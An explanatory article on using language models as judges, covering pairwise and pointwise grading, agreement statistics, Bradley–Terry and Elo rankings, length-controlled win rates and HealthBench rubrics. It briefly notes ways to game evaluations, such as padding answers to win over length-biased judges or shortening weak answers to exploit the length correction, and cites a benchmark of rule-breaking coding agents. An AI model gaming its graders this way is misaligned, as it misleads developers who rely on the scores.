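# How language models judge outputs for preference, quality, feedback, errors and policy compliance

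## What an LLM judge is and the five jobs it does

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that assesses an output, usually one that another model wrote. Developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots, to check a new version before release, and to catch mistakes or policy breaches in individual answers. The practice is also called "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograding". In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, defines it as the use of LLMs "as graders of evaluations, rather than human graders". The term "LLM judge" covers the model, its instructions and the format in which it must reply, and changing any of these can change the judge's error rates.

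The input has up to four parts: the user's request, one or more answers to it, the criteria for judging them, and sometimes a reference answer written or approved by a person. Written criteria, with or without points attached, are called a rubric. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the procedure as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J receives n candidate answers and returns a result R. The judgment is pointwise with one candidate, pairwise with two, and listwise with more.

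*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more mechanical definition, E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material being judged, C is the surrounding context (mostly the prompt template), ⊕ joins the two, P is the model's probability distribution over text, and E is the resulting evaluation. Under this definition, a judge produces an evaluation the way it produces any other text, piece by piece from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same input can differ. The judge can also use only the prompt and what the model learned in training. Without a shop's refund policy in the prompt, it can only guess whether a stated refund period is right.

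According to Gu and colleagues, a judge's output may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The verdict is the part of the output that someone counts or acts on. Many judges also write a critique, which explains what is wrong with an answer and how to improve it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) distinguishes judges that write the critique before the verdict, those that write it afterwards, and those that give only a verdict. In a common set-up for open-ended tasks, the judge considers one criterion at a time, writes a critique and then answers true or false.

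### Why developers turned to language models

Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers have long used for translations and summaries, score an output by how much its wording overlaps with a reference text. If an online shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery, the reference answer might be "You have 30 days to return the kettle". A chatbot that writes "You have 60 days to return the kettle" would get a high score despite the error, because only one word differs. "Refunds stop thirty days after delivery" is correct but would score low, since the only word it shares with the reference is "days".

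People can tell these answers apart, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly". Gu and colleagues add that expert ratings can be inconsistent.

Two papers from 2023 did much to establish the alternative. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a criterion such as coherence, then had it write its own evaluation steps and fill in a form with a score from 1 to 5. The final score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which the team estimated by sampling GPT-4 20 times. On a set of news summaries, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Three versions of ROUGE had correlations of 0.165 to 0.205, and the best earlier method, a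 neural evaluator called UniEval, had reached 0.474.

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench to evaluate chatbots, using 80 multi-turn questions in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding. They described judges that compare two answers, grade a single answer, or grade with the help of a reference solution. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. Both teams also found signs of bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for text written by a language model.

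Developers use LLM judges alongside the other methods. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends ordinary code wherever code can do the checking, an LLM judge where it cannot, and people for validation. In its example test of a support agent handling a refund request, code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and processed the refund, while an LLM judge assesses whether the reply showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and kept to the policy that the agent had looked up.

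### The five jobs

Suppose a customer of the shop asks for a refund 40 days after her kettle arrived. Answer A, from the shop's chatbot, apologises, tells her she is still within the 60-day limit, and offers to email a return label. Answer B, from a newer version of the chatbot, says in one curt sentence that the 30-day limit has passed. A competent judge with the refund policy in its prompt might return the following.

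| Job | Output | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two answers | Winner: B | Which version of the chatbot to keep |
| Scoring one answer | Answer A: 2 out of 5 | Whether quality is high enough, or has fallen |
| Writing feedback | "Friendly and clear, but the refund period is wrong. Give the 30-day limit, explain that it has passed, and drop the return label." | How to revise answer A |
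| Finding errors | Second sentence, "60 days": the limit is 30 days | Which passage to correct |
| Checking compliance with a written policy | Violation of the rule "State refund terms exactly as published" | Whether to block answer A or pass it to a member of staff |

The first output is a pairwise comparison. Some judges must choose a winner, while others may declare a tie. Gu and colleagues also describe a format that separates a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. The result is relative, so if both answers had promised 60 days, a judge could still have preferred the friendlier one, and the shop would have learned nothing about the mistake. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* notes that comparison is of limited use when there is no second answer, or when the evaluator needs a finer scale for differences in quality.

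A pointwise score doesn't require a second answer for comparison, so a team can set a minimum score for release or track quality across versions. Anthropic recommends regression tests, which check that an agent still handles the tasks it used to handle. Their pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means that something has broken. A score alone doesn't show what to fix. The same model may also score answer A above answer B but choose B in a direct comparison. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes this inconsistency to internal circuits specific to each output format.

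Feedback goes to whoever revises the answer, often the model that wrote it. Gu and colleagues describe loops in which the judge returns "Modification needed" and the system starts another round. The quality of the next draft matters more here than the verdict. If answer A gives the customer the wrong date, a comment that it could be warmer might be fair, but the revised answer would still have the wrong date.

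A judge that looks for errors must identify where they are. Two judges may both fail answer A, one because of the 60 days and the other because of an imagined fault in the return label. A pass-or-fail test would rate them equally, but the second would send an editor to the wrong sentence.

A policy label records whether an answer follows a written rule, regardless of the answer's general quality. If the shop's rules required every refusal to mention the manufacturer's warranty, answer B would violate them even though it would win the comparison. If the policy covered only abusive language, answer A would comply despite its wrong date. Developers use individual labels to block answers, and large sets of labels to estimate how often a model breaks a rule.

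These jobs also appear outside customer support. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies and found judges that scored an output against a rubric, compared two candidates, checked facts against a reference or assigned a safety label. Of the five jobs, only written feedback is missing from its list. The International Network advises evaluators to decide the purpose of an evaluation first, because every later choice depends on it, including how to score and report the results.

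### Measuring a judge against people

The usual way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers. The right measure depends on the form of the verdict. In the medical studies, researchers commonly used correlations for continuous scores, win rates for comparisons, and Cohen's kappa or standard classification measures for labels. The basic measures need only pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose people and a judge each assess 100 of the shop's refund answers.

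| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| **Judge: fail** | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

People and the judge each pass 80 answers, but they disagree on 14. The judge wrongly passes seven answers and wrongly fails seven others. These errors cancel out in the pass rate, so a manager who looked only at that rate would find no fault with the judge.

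**Sensitivity** is the share of truly positive cases that the judge marks positive. With "pass" as the positive class and people's verdicts as the truth, it is 73/80 = 0.91. The bad answers don't affect this number, so a judge that passed everything would have a sensitivity of 1.

**Specificity** is the share of truly negative cases that the judge marks negative, 13/20 = 0.65. Of the 20 answers that people fail, the judge passes 7, and the polite promise of 60 days could easily be among them. Specificity doesn't count the good answers that the judge rejects. With only 20 cases, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.43 to 0.82. Which class is called positive is a convention, but if "fail" were positive, specificity and sensitivity would swap values, so any report of them has to name the positive class.

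*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) favours this pair of measures because neither depends on the proportion of good answers in the sample. For the same reason, the pair does not show how likely a single pass is to be right. In the table, 73 of the judge's 80 passes are right. If only 20 answers in 100 were good, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would pass about 18 of them and 28 bad ones, so most of its passes would be wrong.

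**Raw agreement** is the share of answers on which the judge and people give the same verdict, here (73 + 13)/100 = 0.86. But a judge that passed everything would still agree with people on 80 of the 100 answers while catching no mistakes. Collot and colleagues report a test in which 8.3% of responses were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and had an overall accuracy of 0.85. Another caught only 57% but had a higher accuracy, 0.90, because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless responses.

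Raw agreement also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, close to the figure for the refund table. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, giving a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. It was too strict, often failing answers that were accurate but short on detail. The refund judge makes both errors equally often, but bad answers are so scarce that it passes a third of them.

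**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If the judge and people each passed 80% of answers at random, both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. With Pₒ for observed agreement and Pₑ for chance agreement, the formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56.

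The judge's agreement with people is 56% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is a kappa of 0.56. Kappa stays the same if the two raters are swapped, whereas sensitivity and specificity are calculated by counting the people's labels as correct.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance does not explain the whole gap. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The paper's raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest.

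Kappa can be low simply because one class is rare. If the refund judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity but people failed 2 answers in 100 instead of 20, raw agreement would rise to 0.91 and kappa would fall to 0.19. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, reports that Gemini-3-Flash, acting as judge, had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others that hardly ever occurred. The paper attributes the low values to that rarity, but a judge that missed nearly all the violations could also produce them. Only the underlying counts can distinguish the two explanations.

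Collot and colleagues therefore prefer Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and does not change with the share of bad answers. In the refund table J is also 0.56, because it equals kappa whenever the judge and people pass the same number of answers. J does not show whether a judge is worse at passing good answers or at catching bad ones. A judge with the two rates reversed, rejecting many good answers and catching nearly all bad ones, would have the same J.

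Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the Landis and Koch scale, which *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The refund judge's agreement is therefore "moderate", but that label doesn't show that the judge would let through 7 bad answers in 20. An overall kappa can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models judge chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their kappas against the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but agreement on single criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

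## Deciding which of two answers is better

A pairwise comparison starts with a criterion. If the judge is told only to pick the better reply, it has to decide how to weigh a friendly tone against a wrong refund period. The shop could tell the judge to prefer the reply that states the policy correctly, and to consider tone only if both do. The prompt then includes the customer's message, the refund policy and the two replies, and allows three verdicts: A, B or tie.

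### Running both orders

Many judges have position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. An answer won only if the judge preferred it in both orders; otherwise the result was a tie.

| Verdict with A shown first | Verdict with B shown first | Result |
|---|---|---|
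| A | A | A wins |
| B | B | B wins |
| A | B | Tie (the judge chose the first reply twice) |
| B | A | Tie (the judge chose the second reply twice) |
| Tie in either order, or in both | | Tie |

If the two replies swap places between runs but the prompt always labels the first one "A", the letter refers to a different reply each time. The developer must therefore work out which reply each verdict favors before combining the results.

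Suppose the shop is choosing between two possible replacements for its chatbot, version A and version B, and has both answer the same 100 customer messages. The judge prefers A's reply in both orders on 60 messages and B's reply in both orders on 25. On the remaining 15 its verdict changes with the order, so they count as ties. A tie is worth half a win, which gives A a win rate of

(60 + 0.5 × 15) / 100 = 67.5%.

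With 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 59% to 76%. The judge's preference for A is unlikely to be due to chance, but its strength is uncertain.

A's win rate depends on how ties are counted. If A wins 60 comparisons, loses 25 and ties 15, leaving out the ties gives 60/85 = 70.6%, and counting them as wins for A gives 75%. A published win rate means little without its tie rule, and a developer who chooses the rule after seeing the verdicts can choose the one that gives the most favorable result.

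Using a single order is also risky because of the 15 unstable pairs. If the judge chose whichever reply came first on those messages, A would win 75 times when always shown first and 60 times when always shown second. As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues mention running each comparison once in a random order, which takes half as many comparisons as running both orders. A would then have an even chance of winning each unstable pair, so its expected score would still be 67.5. Any single run could easily be two or three wins off, but this matters less as the number of messages grows.

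Another option is to use the probability the judge assigns to each answer instead of its final choice. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) averages these probabilities over both orders. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, a mild preference for A. The stricter rule would call this a tie.

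### From comparisons to a ranking

With more than two models, a ranking has to combine results from different match-ups. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Solving for the difference in scores gives θᵢ − θⱼ = ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. A 75% win rate means odds of 3 to 1, so the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. Version A's 67.5% corresponds to a difference of 0.73, and an even match to 0. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so whoever fits the model must choose a zero point, for example by making the scores sum to zero.

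The model also predicts the result of one match-up from the results of others. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats a third version, C, 75% of the time, the two score differences are ln 3 each and add up to ln 9. A should then beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Real results rarely fit together this exactly, so the software finds the scores that make all the observed results, taken together, most probable.

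The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes an alternative, the Davidson model, which adds a parameter for how readily ties occur.

Leaderboards often convert the scores to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, so a 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 points. The original Elo method updates the ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Fitting Bradley–Terry to all the results at once avoids this.

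Elo ratings need error bars, just as win rates do. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses LLM judges to blindly compare models' work on professional tasks. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1866 points, Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. Each rating had a margin of error of 25 to 27 points either way, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The firm fixes one reference model's rating at 1600, and the other ratings are meaningful only relative to it.

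### All pairs or one baseline

Comparing every pair of n models takes n(n − 1)/2 match-ups, or 190 for 20 models. Comparing 19 of them with the twentieth, as a fixed baseline, takes only 19. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses GPT-4 Turbo as its fixed baseline. If a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, comparing all 20 models with each other on 805 instructions would take 305,900 calls to the judge, while comparing 19 with a fixed baseline would take 30,590.

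Some developers have avoided pairwise judging because it requires so many comparisons. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, describe it as typically more reliable than scoring answers one at a time, but they chose scores for their 21 models because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The problem is worse when ranking individual cases. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses language models to prioritise cases from homelessness datasets, with hundreds of cases in a ranking. Comparing every pair among 300 cases would take 44,850 comparisons.

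Comparing models only with a baseline saves money, but it assumes that verdicts are transitive, meaning that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. Suppose the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If X is the baseline, Z ranks above Y because Z beat X and Y lost to X, even though the judge prefers Y to Z. If Y is the baseline, X ranks first and Z last. An all-pairs design records the whole cycle, but Bradley–Terry cannot represent it. It gives the three models equal scores and predicts an even contest in every match-up, although the judge had a clear favourite in each. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* warns that forcing such verdicts onto a single scale can distort the ranking.

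Ties can cause a milder kind of intransitivity, which *TrustJudge* (2025) defines separately. The judge rates X equal to Y and Y equal to Z, but prefers X to Z. A judge that can detect only large differences would do this even if all three verdicts were reasonable.

Xu and colleagues measured intransitivity across 20 models, using AlpacaEval's instructions and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge's verdicts on three models were intransitive on about 4% of instructions when the models clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, was intransitive on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of how much the models differed. Averaged over all the instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts contained no cycles between models, though a few appeared when the team randomised the order of the two answers instead of judging them in both orders.

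Even without cycles, the choice of baseline changed the ranking. When the team used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. This test is strict, because two neighbours that swap places both count as having moved. But any two of the rankings agreed on only 61% of positions on average, so a model's exact place in a baseline ranking is weak evidence.

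Playing all the match-ups and fitting Bradley–Terry brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for one of two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.950 to 0.964, with both methods adjusted for answer length. The gain is modest for ten times as many comparisons. Xu and colleagues also tested a smaller tournament that matches each new model against opponents near its estimated strength. It takes about five match-ups to add a model to a leaderboard of 20, and it gave results almost as good as the full set.

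In the same experiments, giving the judge a tie option increased both its position bias and its intransitivity, which complicates the advice to allow ties. A developer can leave the option out and count a pair as tied when the judge gives conflicting verdicts on it, but then two equally good answers tie only if the judge is inconsistent.

### How much inconsistency matters

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers worry too much about flipped and intransitive verdicts. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood, the measure of fit that the software maximises, by exactly the difference between the two texts' scores. The change is 0.08 if one text should beat the other 52% of the time, and 2.94 if it should win 95% of the time. Mistakes on close pairs therefore have little effect on the fit, and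 they tend to average out.

To test this, they had six small models compare 200 school texts, which teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays with human marks. Flips occurred mostly between texts of similar quality. There were essentially no true cycles, and most of the intransitivity came from ties. The models' rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.67 to 0.83.

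On the school texts, the smallest Gemma model gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, and when its verdict changed with the order, it always chose the text that came first. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Running both orders turned Gemma's flips into ties, and the remaining verdicts were enough to rank the texts roughly.

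Agreement with people on individual pairs can mislead in the same way. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that each matched human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs. Some made mistakes evenly across all pairs, while others made more of them on easy pairs, where the texts differed greatly in quality. The more a judge's mistakes fell on easy pairs, the worse it recovered the human ranking.

This is useful for ranking models of very different strength, but less so for the shop, whose two versions may differ only slightly. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the competitors are close. Their evidence comes only from educational texts, because they knew of no chatbot data with human quality scores for each answer.

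### Length-controlled win rates

Judges often favour longer answers, so a developer can raise a model's win rate by making it wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, using the judges of the time. The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo's own standard answers, which have a 50% win rate against themselves by definition. Telling the model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

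Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. It begins with a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction x:

P(model m beats baseline b) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ],

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as in Bradley–Terry. The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length on the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so a thousand extra words count for little more than a few hundred. The third term allows for instructions that are harder for the baseline than others.

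After fitting the regression, the team set the length term to zero, recalculated the probability for each instruction and averaged the results. Suppose version A's replies were longer than version B's, and A won 67.5% of the comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.73. If all the instructions were alike and the length term accounted for 0.53 of the log-odds, the remaining 0.20 would give a length-controlled win rate of 55%.

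On AlpacaEval, the correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were shorter than the baseline's, from 29.0% to 40.4%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The method can also raise a model's win rate too much. If a model cuts its answers short only on the instructions it handles badly, the regression may attribute those losses to length. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on the length term to limit this. Models could still gain from length after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% as its developers changed the answer length they asked for.

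A reply that explains how to return the kettle is longer than one that doesn't, and the explanation may make it better. The regression can't separate useful length from padding, so the adjusted rate removes the effect of both. The uncorrected rate is still relevant if customers will see the answers at their actual length.

### Agreement with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how a pairwise judge performs on harder material. The team collected tasks from 44 occupations, averaging seven hours' work each, and had experts compare models' work with a professional's. The experts saw unlabelled files, though some could probably have guessed the source because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so the team built an automated grader on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons for a public set of 220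 tasks.

To measure agreement, they coded a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the professional's as 0, and a tie as 0.5. If H is an expert's verdict and A is the grader's, their agreement is 1 − |H − A|. Matching verdicts score 1, opposite preferences score 0, and a tie paired with a preference for either side scores 0.5. The grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts.

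This scale makes both scores look high and the five-point gap between them look small, because a grader that answered "tie" every time would score at least 50%. Zheng and colleagues found the same 66% agreement between GPT-4 and human raters on MT-Bench, but they counted only identical verdicts, so random guessing would have scored 33%. Human raters agreed with one another 63% of the time on that measure. The study's more often quoted figure of more than 80% agreement leaves out ties.

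GDPval's grader also matched experts less well on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, where a developer might most want to use it. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own answers. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. They marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, for reasons such as the grader's lack of internet access, and still recommend using human experts as the main graders.

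Choosing the better of two answers is difficult partly because experts can disagree about which document they prefer even when they agree almost perfectly on whether each one meets a requirement. *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, applied GDPval's agreement measure to pass-or-fail verdicts on specific criteria. Its LLM judge matched experts 96.2% of the time, and the experts matched one another 99.8% of the time. The tasks and judge differed from GDPval's, so the question format can't explain all of the difference in agreement.

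### Where a relative verdict is enough

Comparison works well for choosing between things that already exist. The shop can use its 67.5% to pick version A over version B, and a developer can use a judge to pick the best of several drafts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers. When the judge scored each answer separately, 59.8% of the pairs were tied, but only 3.9% were tied when it compared the answers directly. Choosing by score achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and choosing by comparison achieved 61.2%.

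Comparisons also supply training data. Each verdict yields a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training on these makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. *FairJudge* (2026) lists this preference training alongside evaluation as a main use of LLM judges. Pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped make poor training data, because a label taken from one order may reflect only the answer's position.

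Choosing the better of two answers doesn't establish that it is good enough, since it may only be the less bad of two poor answers. In training, a preference between two wrong answers teaches the model to produce the more appealing mistake. A demanding baseline helps. GDPval compares a model's files with those of an experienced professional, and experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's files as better than or as good as the professional's. That is more informative than a win over another chatbot. But experts can still prefer a file for its layout when it contains an error that makes it unusable, and a file that narrowly loses can still be usable.

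AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects, uses both kinds of judgment. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, LLM judges check each submission against pass-or-fail criteria to see whether the model did the task, and compare pairs of submissions on depth of analysis and on presentation. For each comparison, the firm draws one judge from a panel of three models by different developers, to reduce bias towards any one model family. It then converts the pass rates into simulated match-ups and combines them with the pairwise results into one Elo rating. That rating is relative, so a buyer who needs to know how often a model meets the requirements has to look at the pass rate.

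## Giving a single answer a quality score

The meaning of a pointwise score depends on its scale. The scale's designer has to choose between one overall grade and a separate grade for each criterion, set the number of levels, and define what each level means.

### Designing the scale

An overall grade needs only one call to the judge and gives a number that anyone can read, but it leaves the judge to decide how much each quality counts. Answer A from the shop's chatbot is friendly and clear but promises a refund period of 60 days instead of 30. A judge could plausibly give it a 4 for its manner or a 1 for its accuracy. If the judge grades accuracy, completeness and tone separately, the shop can see which grade is low and set the weights itself.

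An overall score can hide a large difference between criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, testing them on about 3,500 health questions. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall. Their main weakness was completeness, for which they earned only 21.6%, compared with 54.2% for accuracy.

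A scoring scale with few levels produces many ties, but adding levels helps only if the judge uses them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 graded answers from 0 to 100 and used only about 20 different values. Converting its scores to a 20-level scale left the results essentially unchanged.

A short scale leaves room to describe every level. The shop might use these descriptions:

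| Grade | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Refund terms correct, question fully answered, polite |
| 4 | Refund terms correct and question fully answered, but curt or hard to follow |
| 3 | Refund terms correct, but something the customer needs is missing |
| 2 | Refund terms wrong, reply otherwise clear and polite |
| 1 | Refund terms wrong, reply also unclear or rude |

Answer A gets a 2 and answer B, the curt but correct refusal, gets a 4. The score descriptions set a rule in advance that an answer with the wrong refund period can't score above 2, however friendly it is. Labels such as "good" and "excellent" would add no information to the numbers. People who check the judge's grades can use the same descriptions, which makes disagreements easier to interpret.

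The grades are in order, but the steps between them may not be equal. On the shop's scale, moving from 2 to 3 means correcting a false promise, while moving from 4 to 5 means being more polite, yet an average counts both as one point. A chatbot that always gets a 3 also has the same average as one that gets 1 half the time and 5 the other half, so the shop should also track the share of replies graded 2 or below.

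### Yes-or-no items with points

A rubric of small items leaves the judge less to decide. The judge answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply states the 30-day limit, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The rubric's writers decide beforehand how many points each item is worth, and anyone who doubts the score can see which items the judge marked as met.

*RubricsTree* (2026), a system for evaluating personal health assistants, compared this yes-or-no approach with a holistic method already used in industry. The yes-or-no scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.876 with those of six experts, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.291 for the holistic method. The questions probably differed in content as well as format, so the yes-or-no format may not account for the whole gain.

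For *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems from Meta, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) gave their experts four rules for writing rubric items. Each item should check one thing, and the judge should be able to decide it without seeing the reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" meets the second rule, but it would not without the number. Items should not overlap, or the rubric will count one mistake twice, and together they should cover everything a good answer needs. The team tried its rubrics on several judges and rewrote items on which the judges repeatedly reported low confidence. Each problem took about 11 hours of work, including the reference answer and reviews.

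### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses such rubrics to grade replies in 5,000 realistic health conversations. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for the UK government's Inspect testing software, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on the benchmark, which has more than 48,000 rubric items.

Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should include and which mistakes it should avoid. Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli and colleagues give two examples: a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. About 30% of the items in their sample had negative points.

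The judge receives the conversation and one item at a time, and decides whether the reply meets it. If item i carries pᵢ points, and mᵢ is 1 when the reply meets the item and 0 when it does not, then

score = Σ mᵢpᵢ / Σ max(pᵢ, 0).

The top of the fraction adds up the points for every item the reply meets. A reply "meets" a negative item by making the mistake it describes. The bottom adds up only the positive points available, so the best possible score is 1. The shop could grade its two refund replies the same way.

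| Item | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that refunds end 30 days after delivery | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that this order is past the limit | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Acknowledges the customer's disappointment | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Offers a refund that the policy does not allow | −8 | Met | Not met |

Answer A scores (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6, and answer B scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. HealthBench keeps negative scores for individual replies and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1, so the average here is 0.1. If the shop raised answer A's score to 0 first, the average would be 0.4, and a reply with a false promise would score the same as one that was merely useless.

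Points earned elsewhere can still make up for a serious mistake. Inspect Evals gives an example rubric for replies to a woman with diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin. It has 22 positive points and a penalty of 8 for inventing clinical information. A reply that met every positive item but invented a clinical fact would score 14/22, or about 0.64. A developer who considers such a mistake unacceptable needs a separate pass-or-fail rule for it.

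HealthBench scores are also hard to interpret as percentages of quality. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 0.13. One likely reason is that 39% of the items concern completeness, and a doctor's short reply misses many of them even if everything in it is correct.

### How OpenAI checked the grader

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its decisions with physicians' decisions on the same items. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data as 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a reply and an item.

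F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, here "met" or "not met", so it is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right, and recall is sensitivity with that class as the positive one. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for both classes, which, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, gives them equal weight however rare one of them is. In the refund table from the first section, F1 is 0.91 for "pass" and 0.65 for "fail", so macro-F1 is 0.78. Physicians marked 77% of the HealthBench items as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

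Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the physicians' examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another, so it matched a physician about as well as another physician would. This is a modest standard because the physicians were split on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of a split more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing facts could reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation.

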